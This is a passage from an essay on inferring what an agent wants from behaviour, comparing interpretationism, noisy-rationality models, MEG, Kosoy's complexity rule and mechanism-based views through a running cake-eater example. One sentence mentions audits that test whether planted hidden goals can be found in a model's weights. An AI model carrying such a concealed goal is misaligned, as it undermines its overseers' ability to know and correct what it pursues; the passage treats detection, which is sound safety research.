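Lewis's principles are common sense about persons, so it's doubtful that they apply to other kinds of mind. Williams accepts this limit, saying that comparable predictions about an alien would require an account of its psychological structure and of what rationality is for it, which we don't have. We may also lack such an account for an AI agent whose actions a world model has to evaluate. The principle of charity would have us credit the agent with values like ours, but a safety guardrail shouldn't be built on that assumption.

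Some systems are easy to interpret even though they are nothing like a person. Dennett describes a pattern that plays chess against itself in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. An observer who realises what the pattern is doing can predict its next state by looking for a good move. The stance works here because chess has a known goal and a known standard of competence. An agent with open-ended aims has neither, and numerical versions of charity have to assume some level of competence for it.

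Lewis's appeal to an agent's kind is also harder to apply to machines. He admits that it can be unclear how broad the relevant kind is, and that different choices may give conflicting answers about what the agent desires. An AI agent's kind might be all copies of the same model, all models trained in a similar way, or all systems that do the same job.

Williams also doesn't think that behaviour alone is enough to justify an interpretation. He considers a creature that matches Sally's experiences and actions but works by consulting an enormous lookup table and judges it "as dumb as a toaster". If the cake-eater worked like that, D might be the right reading of her after all. To find out, an observer would have to examine her internal structure, which Armstrong also wants to use.

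### Whether leftover indeterminacy is harmless

Davidson thought that rival interpretations were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without disagreeing about anything. This is true of some alternatives, since adding 1 to all of the diner's rewards changes nothing that matters, and Lewis likewise treats the zero and the unit of desire as arbitrary. But it isn't true of A and B, because an assistant that picks the wrong one serves the wrong dinner. Dennett also rejects the analogy. In his example, the decision whether to get help for Ella can depend on whether one accepts Brown's account or Jones's, so the two accounts are not just different scales for one quantity.

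Lewis accepts indeterminacy that arises because no interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly and different compromises may be equally good. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. The choice between A and C may be like this if we know only about the diner's meals, since C makes every meal rational while A may fit better with what she says. But Lewis does not accept that two perfect solutions could differ about someone's desires. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

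That response protects the theory from almost any counterexample, but it is less useful to an engineer than to a philosopher because it relies on a further constraint without specifying it. Lewis does say how to describe someone when several interpretations tie. We can attribute to her only the desires that all of them assign or, more boldly, every desire that any of them assigns.

The first option can limit the assistant's regret. Suppose A and C tie, and the diner is tired at four of ten meals. On both readings, she wants salad at the six rested meals, so an assistant can serve it then without risk. If it serves two cakes and two salads at the other four, its regret is 2 on either reading. When the choice was between A and B, no menu could guarantee a regret below 5. Those two readings agree about nothing, so attributing only the desires they share would give the assistant no guidance.

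Suppose a world model assigns 70 per cent to "she wants salad". On interpretationism, if the constraints favour one interpretation of her, the number is the model's probability that she wants salad on that interpretation. The model may be uncertain because it lacks information, such as what evidence she has had, and more information could help. If several interpretations tie for best, the number cannot express uncertainty about which of them is correct. Even when one interpretation is best, the goal variable may not match it. Training a model to predict her meals does not favour A over C, so any tendency to favour A would have to come from the model's prior or from other things it has learned to predict, such as how people describe one another.

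## Formal rules that assume competence

To interpret people charitably, a program needs a precise statement of how reasonable they are. This is usually a formula for noisy rationality, in which people choose better options more often than worse ones. Other rules compare a goal with a rival explanation of the same behaviour, or penalise goals that take many bits to describe. Each rule can exclude some of the trivial readings of the cake-eater, but only with an assumption that somebody has to choose.

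### Noisy rationality and its sign

Under noisy rationality, the probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β × R(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × R(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. For choices with later consequences, the long-run value of each action takes the place of R. The number β measures competence. If salad is worth 1 more than cake, a diner with β = 3 chooses salad about 95 per cent of the time, and one with β = 1 about 73 per cent. At β = 0 she picks either food half the time, and at β = −1 she chooses salad only 27 per cent of the time.

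The formula uses β and R only as a product. Since (−β) × (−R) = β × R, the pair (−β, −R) gives every action the same probability as (β, R). This is the sign-flipped decomposition again. Doubling β and halving the rewards also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the observer has to fix a scale, such as 1 for the better food and 0 for the worse.

The case β = 0 resembles reading D, in which she wants nothing and eats by habit, because her rewards have no influence on what she does. But β = 0 predicts that she is equally likely to choose any option, while a habit planner reproduces her actual meals.

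Most applications require β to be positive. This assumption is normative because it means she is more likely to do what serves her goal than what defeats it. No record of meals could support it, since any record that fits a positive β fits a negative β with the opposite goal equally well.

### One β for both states

Suppose she eats ten meals, choosing salad at the seven when she is rested and cake at the three when she is tired. Under reading A she wants salad. If a single β covers both states, the best fit gives salad a probability of 70 per cent at every meal, which requires β = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The record then has a probability of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022.

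Reading B, in which she wants cake, fits equally well with β = −0.85. If β has to be positive, B fits best with a β close to zero, which gives the record a probability of about 0.0010. The record then favours A by 2.3 to 1, and a hundred meals in the same proportions would favour it by about 3,700 to 1. Her meals couldn't shift the odds between A and B when every planner was possible, but they can now because the assumption has removed the planners under which B would fit.

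This version of A differs from the original, in which the planner takes the worse food whenever she is tired. With a single β, her cake choices are random slips that could occur at any meal. Reading C, in which she wants cake when tired and salad when rested, predicts all ten meals almost perfectly with a large β. Its probability is about 450 times A's. An observer who allows her goal to depend on tiredness will therefore conclude that she always wants the food she chooses.

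Giving her a separate β for each state restores the original readings. Under A, β is large and positive when she is rested and large and negative when she is tired, and under B it is the reverse. If neither β may be negative, the best fit under A makes the three tired meals coin tosses, and the best fit under B does the same for the seven rested ones. The data then favour A over B by 16 to 1, but they still favour C over A by 8 to 1. If only the rested β has to be positive, A and C both fit perfectly.

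### Agents and devices

Noisy rationality presupposes that there is a goal to find. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put the goal in competition with a mechanical explanation. A device, in their terms, is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent is something that an observer describes by the function it optimises. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

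P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals on a list, and M_d is its average probability over all the devices. The rule captures why people describe some machines by their goals. Describing the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

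Their agents take a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over every value from 0 to 1. For a choice between two foods, the average probability of a particular record of T meals, in which she took the better food k times, comes to

1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k meals out of T.

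She took the better food seven times out of ten if she wants salad, and three times if she wants cake. C(10, 7) and C(10, 3) are both 120, so her record has a probability of 1 in 1,320 under either goal. The goals tie because ε can exceed one half, which describes someone who usually takes the worse option. Restricting ε to values below one half would favour salad by nearly 8 to 1.

With more than two actions, the rule can break the tie without that restriction. Suppose a system can move in four directions and always takes the single best one for reaching a balloon. If its goal were to avoid the balloon, every move would be an error, and the rule spreads errors evenly over the three wrong directions. Each move is then a third as probable under the flipped goal, and ten moves together are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times less probable. The inferred sign of the goal therefore depends on assuming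 that errors are scattered, which would be false of someone who always made the same worst move.

The device explanation does much better than either food. A device that learns one habit for rested meals and another for tired ones gives her record a probability of 1/8 × 1/4, or 1 in 32. With only "salad" and "cake" on the list of goals, the rule gives her a 2 per cent chance of being an agent, so it selects D. Adding the goals of readings C and E produces these results:

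| Reading | Probability after ten meals |
|---|---|
| D, a habit | 41% |
| C, she wants exactly what she does | 29% |
| E, she wants the opposite of what she does | 29% |
| A and B together | under 1% |

Orseau and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by keeping the list of possible goals short. A triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, and its only possible goals were to reach one of them. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to 1. They also favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favoured the device explanation by over a hundred million to one.

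In another test, the triangle appeared to change goals halfway. Treating it as an agent with one fixed goal explained its path worse than treating it as a device, but treating it as an agent that could occasionally switch goals explained the path far better than either. An observer could similarly treat the cake-eater as someone whose goal changes whenever she tires. But that is close to reading C, and an observer who allows frequent switches will seldom have to call anything an error.

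For an unlimited list of goals, the paper considers a simplicity prior. If the prior also penalises devices for computing time, everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent explanation's planning is not penalised. One remedy the paper mentions is to count a goal's length twice, giving a goal of ℓ bits a prior of 2^(−2ℓ). A goal that copies a 1,000-bit policy then counts as about 2,000 bits, more than the policy itself. The doubling would count against C and E, but the paper introduces it as a handicap to balance the two explanations and does not claim that it reflects anything about people.

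### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For each level of success that the system might achieve, they take the most random policy that reaches that level, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the competence. In standard decision problems, these policies follow the noisy rationality formula, with one policy for each β. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

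MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(action) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. The second term is the score that an observer would get by assuming random choice.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score for wanting cheese is 0.19. If it always does, the score is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options. By the same calculation, the cake-eater scores 0.08 per meal for wanting salad and the same for wanting cake, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number leaves the score unchanged, and they accept that a policy can be as goal-directed towards a goal it defeats as towards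 one it achieves.

They defend this by saying that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's results on a goal are accidental. Someone who loses every game of chess to a beginner is probably trying to lose. But they also describe an adjustment that makes the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random choice, which would give salad 0.08 and cake −0.08. This adjustment, which they leave out for simplicity, contains the same assumption as a positive β.

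A zero reward always scores zero, so MEG never selects D's goal. But MEG doesn't rule out the habit explanation, because the observer compares each goal only with random choice. C and E both get the maximum of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions. They therefore choose target variables that exclude the actions, so that the utility function can depend on where a mouse ends up but not on which way it turned.

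The score then depends largely on which variables the target includes. If the target is only the food she eats, C and E are unavailable, because both refer to her tiredness. If the target also includes her tiredness, both are available and get the maximum score. Leaving her tiredness out could understate how goal-directed she is. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that follows instructions will look less goal-directed than it is unless the target includes the instruction. Tiredness might be like an instruction that changes what the diner wants, or it might be a disturbance that stops her getting it. The observer has to decide which before computing the score.

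The goal with the highest score can also be narrower than the true one. In their second experiment, an agent had to reach any square in a goal region while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region, the agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching the region became weaker evidence of trying. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one did. Similarly, a diner who would enjoy any salad but always orders from the closest café would appear to want that café's salad specifically. An assistant that acted on this might keep ordering from that café after she had moved house.

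*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The cake-eater's scores support that conclusion somewhat, because they range from zero to the maximum depending on the target. But once an observer has fixed the target, the cake-eater's behaviour determines the score, so someone who rejects the result can say which of the observer's choices they would change.

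### Weighing a goal against the policy that serves it

Vanessa Kosoy disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion directly. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 plan for a mathematical theory of agents, she argues that an observer can ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone. Her proposal uses Kolmogorov complexity, as they do, but in a different way. They looked for the shortest planner and goal that together produce the policy. She looks for a goal that is much simpler than any policy that serves it equally well. For a policy π and a goal U, the score is

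[the smallest K(π′) among policies π′ that serve U at least as well as π does] − K(U).

Kosoy writes g₀(π) for the highest score that any goal achieves. The expected utilities use a fixed prior over environments. Goals that score at or near g₀(π) are the candidates for what the agent wants.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that the cake-eater's policy for her whole life takes 1,000 bits, her intended goal takes 200, and no policy shorter than 900 bits serves that goal as well as she does. Suppose also that some trivial policy, such as staying in bed, takes 10 bits.

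| Goal ascribed to her | Shortest policy that does as well | Length of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| Its opposite | 10 | 200 | −190 |
| Exactly what she does (C) | 1,000 | 1,020 | −20 |
| Nothing (D) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The opposite of what she does (E) | 10 | 1,020 | −1,010 |

C fails because its goal is as long as the policy it is supposed to explain, a case Kosoy discusses. D fails because every policy serves an empty goal equally well. The sign flip fails because someone who generally succeeds at a goal does badly at its opposite, and staying in bed would serve that opposite goal at least as well. Unlike MEG, the formula doesn't allow a negative β, which would cancel the flip. Only success counts in a goal's favour, so the formula assumes that a goal is something the agent tends to achieve.

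The rule isn't useful when applied to her meals alone. The very short policy "always eat salad" satisfies a desire for salad better than her actual behaviour does, so that goal scores about zero at best.

Counting only a program's length may also be too lenient, because a short program with unlimited time could try every plan and perhaps serve her intended goal as well as she does. The 900 bits in the example would then shrink towards 200, and her score towards zero. Kosoy expects to eventually replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure suited to agents with limited computing power, so the lengths in the example should also take some account of the computation a program uses.

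Even then, the rule could treat a regular weakness as something she wants. Suppose that adding "but cake when tired" to the intended goal takes 20 bits. Her tired meals no longer count as lapses under the amended goal, so a rival policy has to do better to match her, which might take 60 more bits. The amended goal would then score 960 − 220 = 740, higher than the intended goal's 700. Nothing in the formula prevents this, though whether it happens depends on the lengths.

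Kosoy also hoped to show that a perfect agent's utility function is nearly unique. She conjectured that any two utility functions for which the same ideal policy is optimal must agree locally, apart from a positive scale factor and a constant. According to a later note in the text, this is false as stated, but other versions might be true.

### What each rule excludes

| Reading | Noisy rationality with β above zero | Agent or device | MEG | Success weighed against length |
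|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, wants what she does | Fits perfectly | Leads among the goals, unless the list or a length penalty excludes it | Maximum, unless the target excludes it | Excluded by the length of the goal |
| D, wants nothing | Excluded, since indifference predicts coin tosses | A rival with half the prior | Zero, since the comparison is with random choice | Excluded if another goal scores above zero |
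| E, wants the opposite | Excluded by the sign of β | Ties with C in two-way choices | Ties with C, unless the score has a sign | Excluded, since she fails at it |
| B against A | Excluded if she mostly eats salad | Tie in two-way choices | Tie, unless the score has a sign | Excluded if she mostly succeeds at A's goal |

The assumption that people succeed more often than they fail rules out the sign flip for nearly everyone. Reading C is harder to exclude because it satisfies that assumption better than A does. To prefer A, an observer has to restrict what a goal may depend on or penalise complicated goals, but the penalty would be small here because a weakness as regular as hers can be described briefly.

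### When the assumed competence is wrong

Assuming a positive β gives the wrong goal for anyone who usually fails to achieve theirs, such as the new mother who wants salad but eats cake at nine meals in ten because she is tired. With one positive β for both states, ten meals favour "she wants cake" by about 40 to 1 and a hundred meals by about 10¹⁶ to 1, so more data only increases confidence in the wrong goal. An assistant that believes she wants cake serves it at all ten meals, which is worse than tossing a coin before each one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out more generally that repeated suboptimal actions mislead any inference that assumes noisy rationality.

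A milder mistake is to assume β = 2 when the true value is 1. The observer then infers rewards half their real size but still ranks her preferences correctly. The assistant therefore still serves the right food, although it may give her wishes too little weight against the price of the salad.

A wrong assumption about patience does more harm. Suppose cake gives the diner 1 unit of pleasure now and takes away 2 units of health next week, and she gives next week only 30 per cent weight. Cake is then worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to her when she chooses. An observer who knows the health loss but assumes she gives next week 90 per cent weight must infer a pleasure of 2.2 to explain the same choices, since 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4. An assistant that plans with that inferred pleasure and the 90 per cent weight will keep serving cake. If her impatience is a failing and 90 per cent is the right weight, each slice leaves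 her 0.8 worse off, since 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine how wrong models of behaviour affect the inferred reward in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

A small error in the predicted behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. With β = 1, a diner who chooses salad over cake 99 per cent of the time values salad 4.6 units more than cake, and one who chooses it 99.9999 per cent of the time values it 13.8 units more. The rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the inferred difference in reward triples, and it grows without limit as the rate approaches 100 per cent.

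Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and they test their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Under those assumptions, if research on human biases halves the error in the model, the bound on the error in the reward halves too. But the result helps only someone whose model is already roughly correct, and an observer who knows only the diner's meals can't check whether theirs is.

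Using an inferred goal to help people raises a further difficulty. Kosoy presumes that an observer could infer a utility function more or less perfectly only for an agent whose score is extremely high. Such an agent already acts almost optimally and needs little help. For a less competent agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever an assistant gained by pursuing it more effectively. She suggests compensating by giving the assistant some advantage, such as faster hardware than the original agent's.

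A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may fail to do so in new ones. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different choice at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that changing a system's circumstances might separate its true goals from ones that merely happened to fit its behaviour. They also think that reverse engineering the algorithms inside a neural network might make it possible to identify its goals in a way that still holds after such changes.

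## The view that goals are fixed by the mechanism inside the agent

MacDermott and colleagues suggested that reverse engineering a neural network might reveal its goals. That could work only if something in the network is a goal. On the mechanism view, a goal is part of the process that steers an agent, such as a stored target that the process uses. Two agents could then behave identically in every possible situation and still have different goals.

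### One policy, three robots

Suppose an engineer builds three robots that all follow the cake-eater's policy. They fetch cake when their batteries are low, which corresponds to being tired, and salad when their batteries are charged.

The first robot uses a lookup table. Its sensors report 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low and whether the salad is on the left-hand counter. The table lists a movement for each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of these facts. The robot finds the row that matches its sensor readings and makes the movement listed there.

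The second robot stores a target, "salad". It predicts where each possible movement would lead and chooses the one that would bring it closest to the salad. When its battery is too low to run these predictions, a reflex steers it towards the nearest smell of sugar, which comes from the cake.

The third robot stores the target "cake" and searches for it when its battery is low. The rest of the time, a reflex that needs a full battery overrides the search and steers the robot towards anything green.

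An observer who watched the robots in all million situations would see no difference, but the engineer can find one by changing what is inside them. If she replaces "salad" with "soup" in the second robot, it fetches soup whenever it is charged, and it works out the routes itself. The first robot has no target to replace, so she would have to rewrite up to half a million rows. A mechanist would conclude that the first robot wants nothing and acts by habit (reading D of the cake-eater), the second wants salad (reading A), and the third wants cake (reading B).

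Theorem 1 does not conflict with this conclusion. The planner that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is a mathematical function that maps each reward function to a policy, without specifying how a machine computes that policy. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the three robots are alike inside. Similarly, a quartz watch and a clockwork watch can show the same time all year, although only the clockwork one has a mainspring.

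### Changing what actions lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for agency that doesn't require looking inside the system, which observers often can't do. They define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a plug does, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that the test by Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does, could misclassify the rock as an agent.

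Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, and let the mouse learn this over many trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese is still on the right 90 per cent of the time but the ice makes it slip the wrong way three times out of four.

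The mouse therefore responds both to where the cheese is and to how its choice affects its position. To find out whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake, the experimenters can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues count a variable as part of the agent's utility if the agent still responds to changes in it after the experimenters cut off that variable's further effects.

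The same test could separate two goals that the cake-eater's ordinary meals do not separate. She may want salad because she thinks it is healthy or because she likes it. If she read convincing evidence that soup was healthy and salad was not, she would switch to soup in the first case but probably not in the second.

However, these results are all still behaviour. Her complete policy already includes what she would do after reading about soup, so Theorem 1 still applies. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies an agent's decisions and utilities, but the proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change. A mouse that always goes where the cheese is least likely to be also switches sides when the cheese moves, and also ignores the ice once the cheese no longer depends on its position. The method would therefore produce the same diagram for this mouse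 as for one that seeks cheese. It can establish that a mouse's choices are about cheese, but it needs the assumption of optimal response to tell whether the mouse wants cheese or wants to avoid it.

A large enough lookup table could also pass the test, if it had a row for every piece of news the robot might receive. But each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the table, and with 100 facts it would need about 10^30 rows, far more than any robot could store. So a system that adapts sensibly to many changes nobody prepared it for is very unlikely to be using a table. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence about a mechanism if the observer knows something about how much the mechanism can store.

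Under this test, the object an observer wants to understand is sometimes not an agent by itself. If someone turned a heater into a cooler, its thermostat would carry on as before, but the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they say that for most systems that learn by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the resulting policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. On this account, an observer who wants to know what a finished system is for may have to study how its makers produced it.

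### Goals as control representations

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat goals as control representations, which are mental states that direct behaviour towards what is likely to achieve them and combine flexibly with knowledge of the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury adds stretching to her training when she learns that it helps. Psychologists use this flexibility to tell goals from habits. In a reward devaluation experiment, they might move the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it has a representation of a goal.

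Goals can also combine in a way that behaviours cannot. In Abel and Ho's example, a rat has learned two routes to a big cheese, one that collects a small blue cheese on the way and another that collects a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese without either of the small ones. A rat that combines the two goals can plan a new route that collects all three cheeses. Taking that route is evidence for a stored goal, since the rat has never followed it before.

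The second robot has a representation of this kind, because it can use its target together with any new information about the counters. But Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's internal form from its content, as linguists distinguish syntax from semantics. In reinforcement learning, the form is the rewards and the content is a preference ranking of policies, so two different sets of rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. Similarly, eating out less and cooking at home more are nearly the same goal, although the second is easier to plan from. By this standard, Readings A and B differ in content because they rank the cake-eater's possible policies in opposite orders.

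So a mechanist can't identify a goal from a stored number alone. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until we know how rewards combine into totals and how those totals rank policies. Whether a high number marks something to pursue or avoid depends on the rest of the mechanism.

### Wanting and liking

Each robot has at most one target, but a brain may have several processes that could count as the goal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish liking, the pleasure of getting something, from "wanting", a cue-triggered urge that depends on the brain's dopamine systems. They use the quotation marks to separate this urge from ordinary wanting, which *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains is a desire with a goal that the person could state.

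Experiments on rats have shown that "wanting" and liking can each occur without the other. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, these rats made the same facial expressions as normal rats. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever rats encountered a rod that gave painful shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks remained unpleasant.

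Robinson and Berridge also describe a study of cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they were trying them equally often, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour indicates that they "wanted" cocaine, but they reported no preference and no pleasure. Someone looking for the goal inside them would first have to decide which process to look for.

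Some researchers doubt that "wanting" and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Rolls's theory, in which a single specification of a rewarding object accounts for both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it. Genes would then have to specify each goal only once, and the paper describes the separation of "wanting" from liking as apparent. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* takes the middle position that the two should generally rise and fall together but can diverge in cases such as addiction. If so, one coarse goal variable may be adequate for most people most of the time, but fail for people whose urges no longer match what they enjoy.

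Suppose neuroscientists found that the sight of cake triggers an urge in the cake-eater when she is tired, that she can state a desire for salad at any time, and that she enjoys cake more than salad. Her stated desire supports reading A, and her enjoyment supports reading B. The neuroscientists would know how each process works, but would still have to decide which one counts as what she wants.

These distinctions also complicate the devaluation test. Robinson and Berridge argue that an intense urge could keep an action going after its outcome has lost its value, so not every such action should be called a habit. People with addictions often have to solve new problems each day to get money, find a dealer and agree on a deal, which a fixed habit could not do.

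### Wiring without labels

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can run the agent in any situation, and so learn its whole policy. With white-box access, the observer can also follow its algorithm step by step. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows what each part means, for example that one module holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions. Armstrong thinks that a preference for simplicity works well for inferring an algorithm from a policy, but fails for inferring what the algorithm's parts mean.

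Suppose the engineer hands over the first robot's program with every name replaced by a random string. An observer can see a table and a step that looks up a row. The observer could call the whole program a habit and say that the robot has no preferences, which gives reading D. The observer could also call the table a list of what the robot wants and the lookup step a planner that always does what the list favours. This gives reading C, on which the robot wants to do exactly what it does. Armstrong points out that such trivial labellings are also simpler than a sensible one, because they do not have to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

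Reading the whole program does not always rule out the sign flip either. A fourth robot could store 1 for salad and 0 for cake, and pick the food with the higher number when its battery is charged and the lower number when its battery is low. If the numbers are rewards, the robot wants salad and chooses wrongly when its battery is low. If they are costs, it wants cake and chooses wrongly when its battery is charged.

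In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong imagines an AI with all the world's video feeds, all of social science and perfect predictions of human behaviour. He argues that it could "still conclude that humans are fully rational" without being wrong. One participant in a discussion of his three levels objected that preferences might not correspond to any module, if they were a function of many parts that only outside observers calculated. Armstrong replied that preferences might still turn out to be a natural abstraction once someone had put effort into defining them.

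### Labels from roles

A mechanist can reply that parts get their labels from what they do. An anatomist who had never heard the word "heart" could still discover which organ pumps the blood. A goal also has a recognisable role. The agent compares the predicted result of each action with its goal and chooses the action whose result matches best. New information about the world changes the agent's beliefs but usually leaves its goal alone. If someone replaces the goal, the agent's behaviour changes to suit the replacement across many situations, including ones it has not met before. "Salad" plays this role in the second robot. No row of the first robot's table does, because changing a row affects only one situation. The observer therefore has a reason to reject reading C.

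The role can also settle the sign. Theorem 1 allows a sign-flipped account of the second robot because two reversals cancel out in its behaviour. But the robot's program contains a search that moves towards its target and a reflex that doesn't use the target, with no reversals in either. The fourth robot is harder because its program does contain a reversal, and the role of a goal fits the higher number half the time and the lower number the other half. A mechanist could look in its history for evidence, such as a note from the engineer that the low-battery setting is a wiring fault. Without such evidence, it would be reasonable to say that the fourth robot has no single goal.

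Armstrong could answer that this description of a goal's role is itself a normative assumption, like his own suggestion that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs. This seems right, but the assumption is fairly modest. It applies to every agent, so nobody has to say in advance what the cake-eater wants or when she errs.

It is less clear whether a few such assumptions would be enough for people. Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which the assumptions let an algorithm sort a brain into plausible modules, and a pessimistic one in which preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even many examples don't help. Research on "wanting" and liking gives some support to both. It suggests that the brain has separable processes, but at least three of them could arguably be called preferences.

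### What evidence a world model would need

A coarse agent description leaves out the mechanism. If the mechanism view is right, a world model that infers a goal variable from behaviour alone gets it right only if its prior happens to favour the right mechanism. But the view makes the variable's probabilities easy to interpret, at least for an agent with one part that acts as its goal. A 70 per cent probability for "she wants salad" then reflects ordinary uncertainty about a fact inside her, and the right evidence can change that probability.

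Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two accounts of the cake-eater. In the first, she has a stored desire for salad but lapses, and in the second, she acts purely from habit. Both accounts predict the same meals, so watching her eat leaves the odds at 1 to 1. If a brain scan gives a result that is 90 per cent likely under the first account and 10 per cent likely under the second, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the first. The model can use the scan only if it has already learned how such results relate to desires, which it would have to learn from studies in which researchers had labelled people's desires.

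Experiments that change the mechanism are stronger evidence than scans because they show what each part does. Researchers can run such experiments to a limited extent in animals, as with the rats and the shock rod. Developers of an artificial agent can read and alter every number in its network, but the numbers are unlabelled. Audits of models with planted goals test whether anyone can find the goal in those numbers.

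Behaviour after changes in the environment is easier to collect, but it must be combined with an assumption about the agent's competence. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) simulates a doctor whose patients have diseases that the observer can't see directly. By changing the diseases and watching how the doctor's treatment policy adapts, the observer can work out how common each combination of diseases is and which disease causes which. The recovered causal structure was mostly correct even under fairly loose standards of competence, including one that allowed the doctor to choose the worse treatment whenever the difference in expected utility was below 30 per cent of its usual size. However, like the proof by Richens and colleagues, the method starts from a known goal and recovers only the agent's model of the world.

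People's statements about themselves are the most plentiful evidence in a world model's training data. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that inferences from speech and from actions should mostly agree, and adding rules for when they don't. On the mechanism view, a report is useful if the process that produces it has access to the process that controls the speaker's behaviour. The process behind the cocaine users' reports apparently lacked that access. A goal variable that a model learned mainly from purchases might therefore track people's urges, while one learned mainly from diaries might track the desires they can state.

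The goal that an observer identifies also depends on which variables they include. Kenton and colleagues show that if the variables leave out what an agent ultimately values, their method will label one of its causes as the goal instead. If the cake-eater eats salad for her health and a world model has a variable for food but none for health, the model will record that she wants salad. Its forecasts will be accurate until she reads that the soup is healthier and switches to it.

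A goal variable can be accurate without matching any single part of the agent. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system with two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will earn. The actor's utility is the critic's rating of its action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its ratings. Kenton and colleagues also accept as accurate a coarser description, in which the pair is a single agent that pursues reward. So a mechanist can accept a world model that doesn't copy the agent's internal parts, as long as its goal variable would differ if the mechanism differed in a way that mattered to the goal.

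Developers could check this by telling a world model how the second and third robots behave and what programs they run, then asking what each robot wants. The robots behave the same way but run different programs, so if the model gave the same answer for both, its goal variable would be tracking their behaviour rather than their mechanisms.

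## The view that shared language fixes the meaning

Much of what a world model can learn about people comes from text in which they talk about what they and others want. On the shared-language view, this talk gives a goal variable its meaning. The word "wants" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the model because the model has to account for it everywhere people use it. LawZero's plan for the Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own, relies on something close to this view.

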